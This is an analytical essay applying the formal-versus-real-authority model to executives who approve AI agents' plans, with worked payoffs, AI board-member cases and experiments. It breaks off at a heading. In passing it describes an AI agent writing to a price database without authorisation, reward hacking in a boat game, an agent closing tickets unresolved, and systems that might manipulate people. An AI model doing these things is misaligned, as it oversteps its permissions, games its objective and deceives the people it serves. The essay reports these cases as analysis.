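# Formal and real authority when AI agents hold the relevant information

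## The right to decide and the power to decide

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, including the right to overrule a proposal. Real authority is effective control over which option goes ahead. One person often has both, but when the person with the right to decide knows much less than whoever prepares the decision, real authority shifts to the preparer. Sociologists and economists first described this in ministries and companies, where both sides were people. The same now happens between people and AI agents, which are software systems that gather information and then propose or carry out a course of action with little step-by-step instruction.

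An executive at a retail chain has to set next quarter's prices. An AI agent has analyzed sales records and competitors' prices, estimated the effect of several hundred price changes, and recommended a plan. She reads a two-page summary on a busy afternoon and signs. She had the right to decide and could have changed or rejected the plan, but her signature doesn't show whether she controlled the prices.

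### The terms, applied to one signature

The executive here is the principal, the person or body on whose behalf someone prepares or makes a decision. The AI system is the agent, the party that does the preparing. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) ties real authority to what the principal and the agent each know. If the executive has learned for herself what the possible plans are worth, she picks the one she likes best and has both formal and real authority. If she hasn't, she can't tell which plans would do serious damage, so picking one herself is a bad gamble. She does better to accept the agent's proposal, as long as its aims aren't too far from hers. The agent then has real authority, even though she could overrule it at any moment.

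An executive who had studied every option might well have signed the same plan, so even an unbroken record of approvals isn't enough to establish who was in control.

How much the executive loses by signing a plan without checking it depends on congruence, meaning how well one party's preferred option serves the other. An AI agent's "preferred" plan is the one that ranks highest under the objective its training and instructions have produced, and the word needn't imply any wants. Suppose the agent ranks plans by next quarter's profit margin, while the executive cares about margin and whether customers come back. Aghion and Tirole write α for the fraction of her best achievable payoff that she can expect from the agent's preferred plan, and β for the fraction of the agent's best achievable payoff that it can expect from hers. In their simplest case, only two plans are worth considering, each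 party gains from one of them and gets nothing from the other, and α and β both equal the probability that the two parties prefer the same plan. With a congruence of 0.7, an executive who always signs gets her best plan in about seven quarters out of ten. In the other three, she signs a plan that is worth nothing to her without knowing it at the time.

She might protect herself by asking for evidence, but the kind of evidence matters. The recipient can verify hard information but has to take soft information on trust, so soft information amounts to a suggestion. Last year's coffee sales are hard information because she can look them up. The agent's forecast that customers will accept a 6% rise in the price of coffee is soft, at least until the quarter is over. Aghion and Tirole assume that checking hard information is instant and free, which simplifies their model. A statistical analysis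 that she could rerun with a week and a statistician is hard in principle, but on that busy afternoon it is soft.

Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without knowing independently whether it is the best one for the principal. It can be either deference or abdication. The executive defers to the agent when she has good evidence that she can trust it and can still check and reverse its decisions. For example, the finance department may have audited a random sample of the agent's plans for three years and found that they held up, and she may be able to restore the old prices overnight. She abdicates when she keeps the right to decide but her own aims and judgement no longer affect the outcome, and she has no way to apply them in time. This could happen if the analysts who used to build price plans have left, the agent's objective dates from a strategy the company has since dropped, and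 suppliers and stores act on the new prices before anyone can review them.

By Aghion and Tirole's definition, the deferring executive lacks real authority over this quarter's prices just as much as the abdicating one does. The difference lies in what she could still do. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), a framework for research done jointly by people and AI systems, treats human approval as substantive only when the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial. This standard applies to the whole arrangement, while Aghion and Tirole's applies to a single decision, so an executive can lack real authority over most decisions and still meet the framework's standard.

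People can slide into abdication without making any one bad choice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how this could happen to whole societies. People and institutions hand over decisions one at a time because the automated system seems more capable or reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people contest decisions and revise goals. People could then keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Sienicki and Sienicki present this as a conceptual possibility, offer no evidence that it is under way, and add that delegation alone is not enough to cause it.

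### Where the distinction comes from

The German sociologist Max Weber, writing about modern bureaucracy in the early twentieth century, compared the politician at the head of a ministry to an amateur facing trained experts. The minister gives the orders, but the officials know the files and procedures. Aghion and Tirole start from his remark that officials may exert substantial control over the machinery even though they own none of the means of administration.

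Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means found a similar gap in American business. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), they argued that shares in the largest companies had spread over so many holders that control had passed from the owners to managers who held little stock. The mechanism is a bit different from Weber's. A small shareholder is ignorant partly because she would do all the work of investigating and receive only a tiny part of the benefit. In Aghion and Tirole's account, too, when several owners share the gain from intervening, each intervenes less.

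Herbert Simon's 1951 definition of authority starts with the person who obeys. A boss has authority over a worker when the worker lets the boss's decision determine what he does on the job. The worker will generally allow this only within a limited set of actions, which Simon called his "area of acceptance". Applied literally to the pricing plan, the definition seems to give the agent authority over the executive, because she lets its recommendation determine what she signs, provided the plan looks roughly normal. Distinguishing real from formal authority avoids this odd result. The agent has real authority within the executive's area of acceptance, and she has formal authority both inside and outside it.

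Aghion and Tirole give the example of a corporate chain of authority in which shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may sway the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals. At each link, the party with the right to decide knows less than the party below it. An AI agent that drafts the division's projects adds another link at the bottom. If the division manager doesn't check the draft either, real authority over the project may sit four steps below the shareholders, even though every required approval was given.

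### Four combinations

Since a party can have either kind of authority without the other, there are four cases.

| Formal authority | Real authority | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An owner who sets the prices in a shop she knows well | The AI manager of a company under Delaware's draft bill |
| Yes | No | Outside examiners who see a thesis too late to study it, and pass it | SKAI, a system with a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund |
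| No | Yes | A division manager whose projects head office approves unread | The pricing agent whose plan the executive signs |
| No | No | A junior analyst whose memo a well-informed boss reads and sets aside | Aiden Insight, a non-voting observer on an Abu Dhabi company's board, if the directors know their business |

The rows classify decisions, so the same party can be in a different row from one decision to the next. The executive who signs the pricing plan without the information to evaluate it may, that same afternoon, overrule everyone on store locations, which she has worked on for twenty years.

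In SKAI's row, the AI system has the title and other people decide, which is the reverse of the pricing case. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI as a digital independent member of the fund's board with voting rights. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report, dates SKAI's election to 26 September 2025 and records it as taking part in six of the seven meetings held in the rest of that year. The best evidence of what it did there is a briefing by the fund's managing director for digitalisation, which the Kazakh news site BAQ.KZ (2026) reported in *SKAI в «Самрук-Казына»*. According to the briefing, SKAI writes a conclusion on each item and votes on that basis, and it voted in favour of practically every item, as the other members did. A vote that joins a unanimous board is not decisive, because the motion would pass without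 it.

Even SKAI's vote depends partly on people. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a lawyer's analysis for investors, Ospanov (2025) points out that human operators have to upload SKAI's materials and configure its participation, and that somebody would have to sign its ballot whenever the board votes by correspondence. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by correspondence. Whoever prepares SKAI's inputs may therefore have more say over its vote than the word "independent" suggests.

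SKAI's formal authority is also doubtful. Ospanov cites the Kazakh company statute under which only a natural person can be a director, and Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. A draft Hong Kong listing document for a railway company that the fund owns describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis" (in the chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*). Any influence SKAI has on the fund's decisions probably comes from the other directors relying on its written conclusions, and hardly at all from its vote.

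A board recruiter whom Birchall interviewed knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but calls it "very uncommon". A title can also overstate an agent's formal authority. *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024) presents Aiden Insight as the first AI board member in the Middle East, but the Abu Dhabi Media Office describes it as a non-voting observer at International Holding Company. An observer could still acquire real authority if the directors accepted its analysis without checking it, which would put it in the same row as the pricing agent.

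An AI system with both formal and real authority is so far only a proposal. Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, describes a Delaware bill for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" that would need no directors, executives or employees. A member, roughly the equivalent of a shareholder, would put in the capital, and an AI agent would serve as manager, directing the company as it signs contracts, owns property and goes to court in its own name. The company would have to limit the manager's authority by encoding its permitted activities in the AI, which would check each step against them before acting. These limits look a lot like Simon's area of acceptance written into software. Within them, the agent's decisions would bind the company without a human's signature. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027, and its critics doubt that it answers any real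 need.

### Influence, access and liability

An AI system can influence a decision without having real authority over it. In Birchall's article, a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks an AI system to argue against every deal. The system's objections may well change what the board does. But if the directors understand the deal and can weigh the objections, they are using them to find the option they themselves prefer, and they keep real authority. Similarly, the agent merely influenced the pricing executive if she would have noticed had the plan been bad for her; otherwise, it decided for her.

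Influence of this kind can even add to a principal's real authority. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen and Heide, 2026) starts from the old complaint that part-time directors depend on what management chooses to show them, and argues that AI tools are beginning to narrow this information gap. That would move some control back up the chain that runs from shareholders down to divisions. The argument is about what could happen, and one author works for a company that sells software to boards, but the logic is sound as far as it goes. However, influence starts to become control when the same system also selects what the directors see. Zheng and colleagues make this point about research teams, where whoever controls which hypotheses and alternatives are considered can shape the decision without any right to approve it.

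Technical access is also different from real authority. Suppose the pricing agent finds a way to write to the live price database, which nobody authorised it to do, and changes the prices before the executive has seen a plan. It has determined the outcome by bypassing her decision. Real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense works through the principal's decision. She could say no, but doesn't, because she knows too little to tell when she should. Revoking the agent's credentials ends the unauthorised access but leaves its real authority intact, because an agent that can only write memos may still determine every price in the company if the executive approves whatever it recommends.

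Legal responsibility does not reliably follow either knowledge or control. A fund-services executive quoted by Birchall says that the law cannot hold a bot personally responsible. An executive who signs a bot's pricing plan without reading it may still have to answer for the prices. Zheng and colleagues warn that people can end up responsible for results they had no meaningful way to control.

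## The Aghion–Tirole model of authority

An executive who signs plans she can't judge can get better ones by checking more or by motivating whoever prepares them to work harder at finding good ones. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why it is hard to do both. The agent in their model is an employee who finds effort tiresome and has interests of his own, so for now we replace the AI system with a human pricing analyst.

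### Who learns what, and who picks

The executive and the analyst face at least three projects that look identical at first, and they can carry out one or none. Each project would give the executive a profit and the analyst a private benefit, which includes perks, useful experience and the chance to look able, minus the effort of carrying it out. Doing nothing gives each of them zero. Her favourite project gives her B, and his gives him b. On average, his favourite is worth αB to her and hers is worth βb to him, where α and β are the congruence parameters. For each of them, at least one project is so bad that choosing without information would be worse than doing nothing.

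At the outset, neither of them knows which project is which. If the analyst puts in effort, with disutility gA(e), he learns what every project is worth with probability e and otherwise learns nothing. The executive has the same opportunity, with probability E and disutility gP(E). For both, the first bit of effort adds almost no disutility, and each further step adds more than the last. So e measures initiative and E measures checking, although "checking" is slightly loose because in the main version of the model she investigates at the same time as he does rather than waiting for his proposal. Aghion and Tirole also look at a version in which she waits, and get essentially the same results.

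The principal first decides who will hold formal authority, and then both parties investigate the projects in private. The party without formal authority chooses how much to tell the other about what they found. Finally, the holder of formal authority picks one project or none. The contract can't require the best project, because nobody can describe the projects well enough in advance, so it can only settle who will choose. In the basic version, the principal also can't steer the analyst with bonuses, because he dislikes income risk so much that he doesn't respond to them.

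This gives the following payoffs.

| | Principal holds formal authority | Agent holds formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's payoff | EB + (1 − E)eαB − gP(E) | eαB + (1 − e)EB − gP(E) |
| Agent's payoff | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e) | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − gA(e) |

When the principal holds formal authority, she knows the projects' payoffs with probability E, in which case she picks her favourite and gets B. Otherwise she relies on the agent. If he has learned the payoffs, which happens with probability e, he recommends his own favourite, she approves it, and her expected payoff is αB. If neither has learned the payoffs, no project goes ahead. When the agent holds formal authority, he picks his favourite if he knows it, and otherwise takes the principal's suggestion if she has one.

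If both efforts stay fixed, giving up the right to decide lowers the principal's payoff by Ee(1 − α)B. This direct loss arises only when both parties know the payoffs, because only then does one of them have both a reason to overrule the other and the knowledge to do it well. If only one of them knows the payoffs, that party's preferred project goes ahead whoever has formal authority.

### Why an uninformed principal approves

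Suppose the executive has learned nothing and the analyst recommends project 17. Picking another project blind is still a bad gamble, and refusing gets her zero. Signing gets her αB on average, and α is above zero, so she signs.

The argument also relies on the recommendation being informative. An analyst who had learned nothing would sooner admit it than name a project at random, because some of the projects are terrible for him too. So when he names project 17, she can infer that he has looked, and her only remaining doubt is whose interests the project serves.

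Her formal authority is useless to her here, but Aghion and Tirole point out that this follows from the assumption that no project he would recommend loses her money. If one of three plausible projects would lose her money and the analyst has hard information, she can refuse to sign until he shows her evidence that his proposal isn't that one. She still can't get her favourite, but the right to refuse protects her from the loss. If he has only soft information, she has to decide based on how likely his proposal is to be the bad one.

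### Why checking discourages initiative

Each party keeps adding effort until the next bit costs as much as it brings in. With the principal in charge, the two conditions are

(1 − αe)B = g′P(E)

(1 − E)b = g′A(e)

where g′ is the cost of a little more effort. The left side of her condition is what she gains from knowing. She gets B if she knows and αeB on average if she doesn't, so she checks more when the stakes are high, when she and the analyst want different things, and when he is unlikely to come up with anything. His condition is simpler. What he learns affects the outcome only if she has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. The more she checks, the more often his work is wasted, and the less of it he does.

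In most economic models of supervision, the opposite happens. A tax inspector and a taxpayer both know in advance what counts as cheating, so more inspection makes the taxpayer more honest. But the analyst's job is to find something nobody knows yet, and he has little reason to look if his boss is going to find it out herself and then do what she prefers.

The principal isn't necessarily worse off if checking takes more effort. She knows less and approves more projects she wouldn't have picked, but the analyst finds worthwhile projects more often.

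Handing over formal authority changes both conditions:

(1 − e)B = g′P(E)

(1 − βE)b = g′A(e)

Once the agent has formal authority, the principal's knowledge matters only when the agent has none, so she checks less. The agent works harder because his knowledge now always matters. Aghion and Tirole show that delegation has both effects in general.

### A worked example

Let B = b = 1 and α = β = 0.8. The principal's checking costs E² and the agent's effort costs 0.625e², so their marginal costs are 2E and 1.25e.

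With the principal in charge, the conditions become 1 − 0.8e = 2E and 1 − E = 1.25e. The second, the agent's condition, gives e = 0.8(1 − E). Substituting this into the principal's condition gives 0.36 = 1.36E, so E is 0.26 and e is 0.59. The principal gets 0.265 from the cases where she is informed and 0.346 from the cases where she approves the agent's proposal. Subtracting 0.070 for her checking effort leaves 0.541.

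If the principal delegates formal authority, the conditions are 1 − e = 2E and 1 − 0.8E = 1.25e, which give E ≈ 0.15 and e ≈ 0.71. Her payoff is then 0.586, about 8% more than if she kept the right to decide.

| | Principal in charge | Formal authority delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Checking effort E | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Initiative e | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Chance that at least one of them knows the payoffs | 0.70 | 0.75 |
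| Her expected profit before costs | 0.611 | 0.608 |
| Cost of her checking | 0.070 | 0.022 |
| Her payoff | 0.541 | 0.586 |
| His payoff | 0.428 | 0.429 |

The executive gains from delegating because she spends less time checking. Her expected profit falls slightly, from 0.611 to 0.608, because the analyst's extra initiative doesn't quite make up for her loss of control. Someone who cared only about the quality of the price plan, and not about the executive's time, would very slightly prefer her to stay in charge.

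The result also depends on how congruent the principal's and agent's interests are. If α and β vary together while everything else in the example stays the same, the principal does better to keep formal authority when both are below 0.5 and to delegate it when both are between 0.5 and 1. When both equal 1, the principal and agent always agree, so it makes no difference who has formal authority.

The principal would do better than under either arrangement if she kept formal authority but never checked anything, and the analyst was sure of this. He would raise his initiative to 0.8, she would approve whatever he proposed, and her payoff would be 0.64. But he has no reason to be sure, because once he works that hard, her best response is to check with probability 0.18, since a little checking takes so little effort. He anticipates this and works less, she then checks more, and they return to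 a checking probability of 0.26 and an initiative of 0.59. A principal in this position would pay up to a tenth of the project's value for a way to commit credibly to not checking.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal who already knows a subject very well from experience should keep the right to decide on it, since the agent's initiative adds little there. If her chance of knowing the answer anyway is higher than α, then after delegating she would prefer the analyst to learn nothing. They also report a case that a referee raised, in which the analyst knows, without any research, of a project that is quite good for him and bad for her. Delegation then lets him fall back on that project, so he may search less than he did before. They answer that a sensible contract would rule the project out, or give her a veto over it if its payoffs become known only later. That seems right, but whoever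 writes the contract has to foresee the problem.

Employers also delegate because employees like having a say, apart from any effect on initiative. An employee who can choose his own clothes and hairstyle may accept a lower wage or give way on something else. Setting effort aside, Aghion and Tirole compare the value of the right to decide for the employer, B(1 − α), with its value for the employee, b(1 − β), and find that the employer should delegate decisions where the first is low relative to the second.

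### What else gives the agent real authority

Often the principal can't or won't give up formal authority, perhaps because a few of the agent's possible choices would be disastrous for her. The agent can still gain real authority, and in the model he tends to gain more of it when she checks less. In one intermediate arrangement, the agent acts first and the principal can reverse his decision at some loss to herself.

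The executive can make herself check less by taking on too much work. Suppose she has two analysts on separate tasks, and the cost of her checking depends on the total she does. With the numbers from the example, her chance of knowing the payoffs on each task falls to 11%, each analyst's initiative rises to 0.71, and she gets 0.594 per analyst before the cost of employing them, compared with 0.541 from supervising one. Aghion and Tirole show that the best number of subordinates in their model always leaves the boss overloaded, in the sense that the last one hired wouldn't be worth employing if everybody's effort stayed the same. They argue that playing golf wouldn't work as a substitute, because the analysts would know she could leave the course whenever there was something worth checking, whereas a boss with too many subordinates really is short of time.

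Overload can also be harmful. Aghion and Tirole mention the conglomerates of the 1960s, whose headquarters were often criticized for being responsible for more businesses than they could understand or influence. The calculation above also assumes that she spreads her attention evenly, but she might concentrate on one analyst, who then stops making an effort, and leave the other to do as he likes.

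Several principals can have the same effect. If two equal partners share the profit in the example, each checks less, as small shareholders do. The chance that at least one of them knows the payoffs drops from 0.26 to 0.21, and the analyst's initiative rises from 0.59 to 0.63. This result depends on the cost of checking. If each partner can check up to some level at no cost but can't go beyond it, neither saves anything by leaving the checking to the other, so a second partner adds to the checking and the analyst's initiative falls. The effect is less clear when the principals want different things, as when marketing and manufacturing both supervise one team. Either may veto the proposal, and each may investigate more because neither trusts the other's advice. But if they have to decide jointly, the agent may be able to play them off against each other.

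Suppose now that the analyst does respond to money, and the principal pays him a performance bonus w whenever she makes her full profit. He searches harder because he gains more from finding a good project. She keeps only B − w, so she has less reason to check and overrules him less often. In the example, a bonus of 0.1 that he values at face value raises his initiative to 0.69 and lowers her checking to 0.20. Her payoff falls slightly, to 0.537, so an increase in the agent's real authority isn't necessarily good for her even when it comes with more initiative. If the bonus is worth at least as much to him as his private benefit, he always recommends her favourite project, and it no longer matters much that she can't tell which one that is.

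Aghion and Tirole use this to explain how General Electric was run in the 1980s. Its head office paid little attention to the managers of its mature businesses and controlled them through strict budgets and bonuses. It was much more involved in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where the products were new and good performance was harder to define.

A principal can also build a reputation for restraint. She approves an analyst's plan that she knows is harmless, even though she would prefer another, so that later analysts will have a reason to look for plans. This differs from rubber-stamping because she knows what she is approving. Aghion and Tirole only sketch the idea, and say that it requires a patient principal with enough subordinates to make a reputation worth having.

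Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, give reputation a much larger role than this. They argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority inside an organisation stays at the top whatever anyone has promised. Apparent delegation is then a relational contract, an understanding that both sides keep because they value their future dealings. If they are right, the executive can't simply choose the 0.586 in the right-hand column of the table, because getting it depends on her not overruling the analyst even when she would like to.

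The example shows roughly how hard that is. In the simple case with two serious projects, suppose she learns that the analyst is about to choose the one worth nothing to her. Overruling him gains her 1 today. If it also ruins her reputation, every later decision brings her 0.541 instead of 0.586. So she should hold back only if she expects about 22 more decisions of the same kind and cares about them as much as about this one. That seems feasible for weekly price plans but not for a merger.

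The remaining factor is urgency, and here the order of events matters. The analyst has already made his proposal, the executive has to take it on trust, and she can start at once or investigate first. Every hour she waits is an hour in which the plan earns nothing. Suppose that future profits count as much as present ones, and that she makes discoveries at a constant rate of one per hour, so that if she kept going she would need an hour on average to find the answer. (Aghion and Tirole assume that the rate declines as she goes on, but a constant one is easier to follow.)

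Waiting costs her α in profit per hour but gives her a chance of finding the answer, which would raise her profit by 1 − α for every hour the decision has left to run. The expected gain and the cost balance when the time left equals α/(1 − α) divided by the rate of discovery. With α at 0.8 and a discovery rate of one per hour, that is four hours. If the decision's value lasts less than four hours, she does best to sign immediately, without looking for the answer. A markdown on bread that a shop has to sell by closing time is a decision of this kind.

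If the value lasts five hours, she investigates for up to one hour. 37% of the time, she reaches the end of that hour and signs whatever plan is in front of her. She scrutinizes more trustworthy agents less. At an α of 0.5, she would skip the investigation only for decisions lasting less than an hour, and at 0.95, for anything under nineteen hours. An analyst who knows that she would choose a different plan might therefore be tempted to submit his late. She might then learn to distrust late proposals, although Aghion and Tirole leave this as a conjecture.

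### Testing the model on people

Real authority is hard to measure in an actual company. Counting how often a boss overrules her subordinates is unreliable because, as Aghion and Tirole note, a subordinate who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. In a laboratory, the experimenter at least knows what information each participant had.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned the model into a card game and ran it, with several variations, on 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. A principal and an agent looked at 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's favourite, and the other 33 paid nothing. The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose the card or give it irrevocably to the agent. Both then bought a chance, anywhere from 0% to 100%, of seeing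 all the cards. The player without the right to choose could recommend one card, and the other player then picked. In the main version, people kept the same role for ten rounds and had a randomly chosen partner in each.

A player's own favourite card always paid that player 40 points. Fehr and colleagues varied how much each player got from the other's favourite. The gain from that card over the safe card, as a fraction of the gain from the player's own favourite, is α, which was either one third or five sixths. They calculated what players who cared only about money would do in each case and compared it with what people did.

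| Principal's points from the agent's favourite | Agent's points from the principal's favourite | Predicted rate of delegation | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% |

The model's predictions about who gets their way were extremely accurate. When principals were in charge, those who had seen the cards always chose their own favourite, and those who had not seen them followed the agent's recommendation in 94.1% of cases. This is strong evidence that people rubber-stamp recommendations for the reason the model gives, at least when the game is simple enough for them to understand their position.

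The principals were much worse at giving up the right to decide. They delegated more often where it was profitable, but still far less than 100% of the time. Where each player got 35 points from the other's favourite, principals who delegated earned 30% more than those who didn't. Where the agent got only 20 points from the principal's favourite, they earned 45% more. These comparisons aren't conclusive on their own, because the principals who chose to delegate may have differed from the rest in other ways. But Fehr and colleagues had also asked the principals how hard they expected the agents to work. Based on these expectations, delegation would have been profitable in 68% of the cases where a principal kept control in the 35/35 version, and in 92% of the cases in the 35/20 version. Inexperience wasn't the only reason, since principals in a 50-round version with a larger reward for delegating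 still delegated only 56.5% of the time in the second half.

The prospect of seeing the right card and then watching the agent choose a different one seems to have put principals off delegating. Principals who had just delegated and been overruled were less likely to delegate again than those who had delegated and seen nothing, even though both groups received the same points from the agent's card. Fehr and colleagues also ran a version in which the player without the right to choose could neither look at the cards nor recommend one, which made overruling impossible. Delegation rose to 67.1%, against 41.3% in a comparable version where overruling could happen and delegating was, if anything, more profitable. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people were trying to avoid regret. In line with this, players who turned down more of a set of small gambles were more reluctant to delegate.

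Effort moved in the direction the model predicts, but further than it predicts. Players with the right to choose put more effort into looking than was good for them, and many players without it gave up altogether. Depending on the version, agents in the subordinate role chose to make no effort between 29% and 50% of the time, although a 5% chance of seeing the cards cost only about 0.06 points. They probably weren't punishing principals for refusing to delegate, because they put in about the same effort when a computer assigned the right to choose at random. Having no say seems to discourage some people by itself, beyond the effect of wasted work that the model accounts for. If so, the model understates how much initiative human subordinates can lose when a boss stays in charge.

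All this evidence comes from students, who earned an average of about $35 in the main sessions. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) ran a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, involving 600 frontline procurement officers in 26 districts. They shifted authority from the officers' monitors to the officers and introduced financial incentives. Autonomy alone lowered the prices the government paid by 9%, with no loss of quality.

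Prices may have fallen because officers look harder for a good deal when nobody is going to overrule them, or because the monitors had been getting in the way. The fall alone can't distinguish the two. The setting also differs from the model, in which the executive gives up her own authority over her own profit. In Punjab, the money belonged to the government, and the monitors who lost authority were agents themselves, with interests that may have matched the government's no better than the officers' did. So the experiment is good evidence that a layer of checking can cost an organisation more than it saves, but weaker evidence that an owner should stop checking on her own behalf.

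## The model with an AI agent that is always informed

The trade-off in Aghion and Tirole's model depends on a subordinate who searches less for information when his boss is likely to overrule him. An AI pricing agent may not cut back in this way, since it can run the same analysis every quarter regardless of who makes the final decision.

In the extreme case, the agent always learns what every project is worth without any effort (e = 1 and gA = 0 in the model's notation). Aghion and Tirole exclude this case by assuming that the last step towards certainty takes unlimited effort, so nobody in their paper is ever sure to be informed. The figures below therefore come from applying their model to this case and are not results of the 1997 paper.

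### The worked example with e = 1

Everything else stays as it was with the human analyst. The executive's best project is worth 1 to her, congruence is 0.8, and her checking costs E². The agent's effort condition drops out, and the executive's becomes 1 − 0.8 = 2E, so E = 0.10. She checks less than before because staying ignorant now gives her 0.8 on average, compared with 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.47 when the analyst often found nothing. Her payoff is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.81.

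If she gives the agent formal authority, it always picks its own favourite. Nothing she learns can affect the outcome, so she stops checking and gets 0.80.

| | Human analyst, executive in charge | AI agent, executive in charge | AI agent in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her checking effort E | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Chance that the agent is informed, e | 0.59 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the agent's choice goes ahead | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1 |
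| Projects that go ahead although she would have chosen another | 9% | 18% | 20% |
| Chance that no project goes ahead | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance that she gets her best project | 61% | 82% | 80% |
| Her payoff | 0.541 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

(The percentages use the simple case with two serious projects.)

The executive has much less control than she had with the analyst. The agent's real authority, (1 − E)e, has risen from 0.43 to 0.90, and she signs twice as many plans that she would have rejected if she had known more. Yet her payoff is about 50% higher. With the analyst, nobody knew anything in three of every ten quarters, so no plan went ahead. With the AI agent, a plan goes ahead in those quarters too, and it suits her four times out of five. She also saves most of the time she used to spend checking.

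She could even accept an agent whose aims were much further from hers. With e = 1, her payoff when she stays in charge is ((1 + α)/2)². An AI agent with a congruence of 0.47 would leave her as well off as she was supervising the analyst, whose congruence was 0.8, although she would sign a plan she'd have rejected in 39% of quarters. This assumes that the wrong plan earns her nothing rather than doing damage. If it lost her as much as her best plan earns, an agent that shared her preference 80% of the time would have an α of only 0.6, and her payoff would be 0.64.

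When the principal has information of her own, delegating to a better-informed agent can also leave her worse off. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024), a theory paper, describes how this happens. Her evidence may favour her preferred action strongly enough that an agent with weak evidence would choose it too. An agent with moderately good evidence will sometimes switch to the action it ranks higher, which can hurt her. But the paper also finds that better information for the agent never hurts her if she decides correctly each time whether to delegate.

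### What the last word is worth

The executive gained 0.045 by giving the analyst the right to decide, but she loses 0.01 by giving it to the AI agent. Delegating no longer increases initiative, because the agent searches just as thoroughly when she can overrule it. She also no longer has to convince anyone that she won't interfere. If she doesn't want to check, she can keep the right, leave it unused and get 0.80, the same as if she had given it away. Aghion and Tirole's other reason for delegating, that employees may accept lower wages in return for a say, doesn't apply to software either.

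So she should keep formal authority, but it isn't worth much. It makes a difference only when she has found out what the projects are worth (10% of quarters) and the agent has picked a different one from hers (20% of those). Both happen in 2% of quarters, for an expected gain of 0.02, and the effort of checking offsets half of that. If waiting for her signature reduced a project's value by even 1%, the remaining advantage would be gone.

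Suppose the agent is informed with a fixed probability e, whoever is in charge. The value of the right first rises with e and then falls. It is zero at e = 0, because there is never a proposal to overrule. It peaks at about 0.028 when e is around 0.56, then declines to 0.01 at e = 1.

Congruence has a bigger effect. With e = 1, the right to overrule is worth (1 − α)²/4, which is less than 0.001 when α is 0.95, but 0.06 when α is 0.5 and 0.16 when α is 0.2. An executive who overestimates α will therefore undervalue this right.

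The cost of checking matters too. In *AI as Strategist*, a theoretical paper on AI systems that set a company's direction, Joshua Gans (2025) remarks that if AI lowers the cost of investigation, people can use it to investigate as well. Suppose a second AI system cut the executive's checking cost to a tenth, 0.1E². She would then check everything, her payoff would rise to 0.90, and the right to decide would be worth 0.10. She would regain all the real authority if she could rely on the second system's findings, which raises the question of that system's congruence.

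### Whether an AI needs a private benefit

An AI pricing agent gains no perks or career advancement from a project, so one could object that there is no reason for its recommendations to differ from what the executive wants.

But the private benefit no longer affects her payoff, since neither b nor β appears in it when e = 1. They mattered before because they determined how hard the analyst worked. The model now requires only that the agent's top-ranked plan sometimes differs from hers.

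Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why it will. They compare an AI system's reward function, which scores how good each outcome is, to an employment contract. No contract covers every contingency, because the people who write it can't foresee everything, find some things too expensive to spell out, and can't describe others in enforceable terms. Designers of reward functions have the same trouble. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around scoring targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps as routine and largely unavoidable.

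They call a system "weakly strategic" if it does well by its stated reward at the expense of what people really value, and "strongly strategic" if it might rewrite its own reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people. The calculation above requires only a weakly strategic system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a mundane example in which a customer-service agent is told to resolve tickets quickly, so it closes them unresolved.

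A human boss can raise α through recruitment, training, career paths and rules about what subordinates may do, according to Aghion and Tirole. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that an executive who rents a model from a vendor has fewer options. Vendors train their models towards values such as safety and honesty before selling access, and the customer can change the prompts and workflow but not the training. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because the company delegates to a system whose limits a third party has set.

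Park tested the extent of these limits with 20 business scenarios, each offering two options, and with tasks in which models ranked the interests of different stakeholders. After this training, Meta's Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to do so. The commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as rigid, but Park couldn't compare them with versions without this training, so the evidence about the cause is weaker for those models. The training also changed which stakeholders a model favoured rather than making it neutral. There may therefore be a limit to how much better prompts can raise α when the executive's priorities differ from the vendor's.

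A low α of this kind isn't always bad. If training stops an agent from recommending a plan that deceives customers, the agent becomes less congruent with an executive who wanted that plan, but most other people will welcome the change.

### Whether the agent has the relevant information

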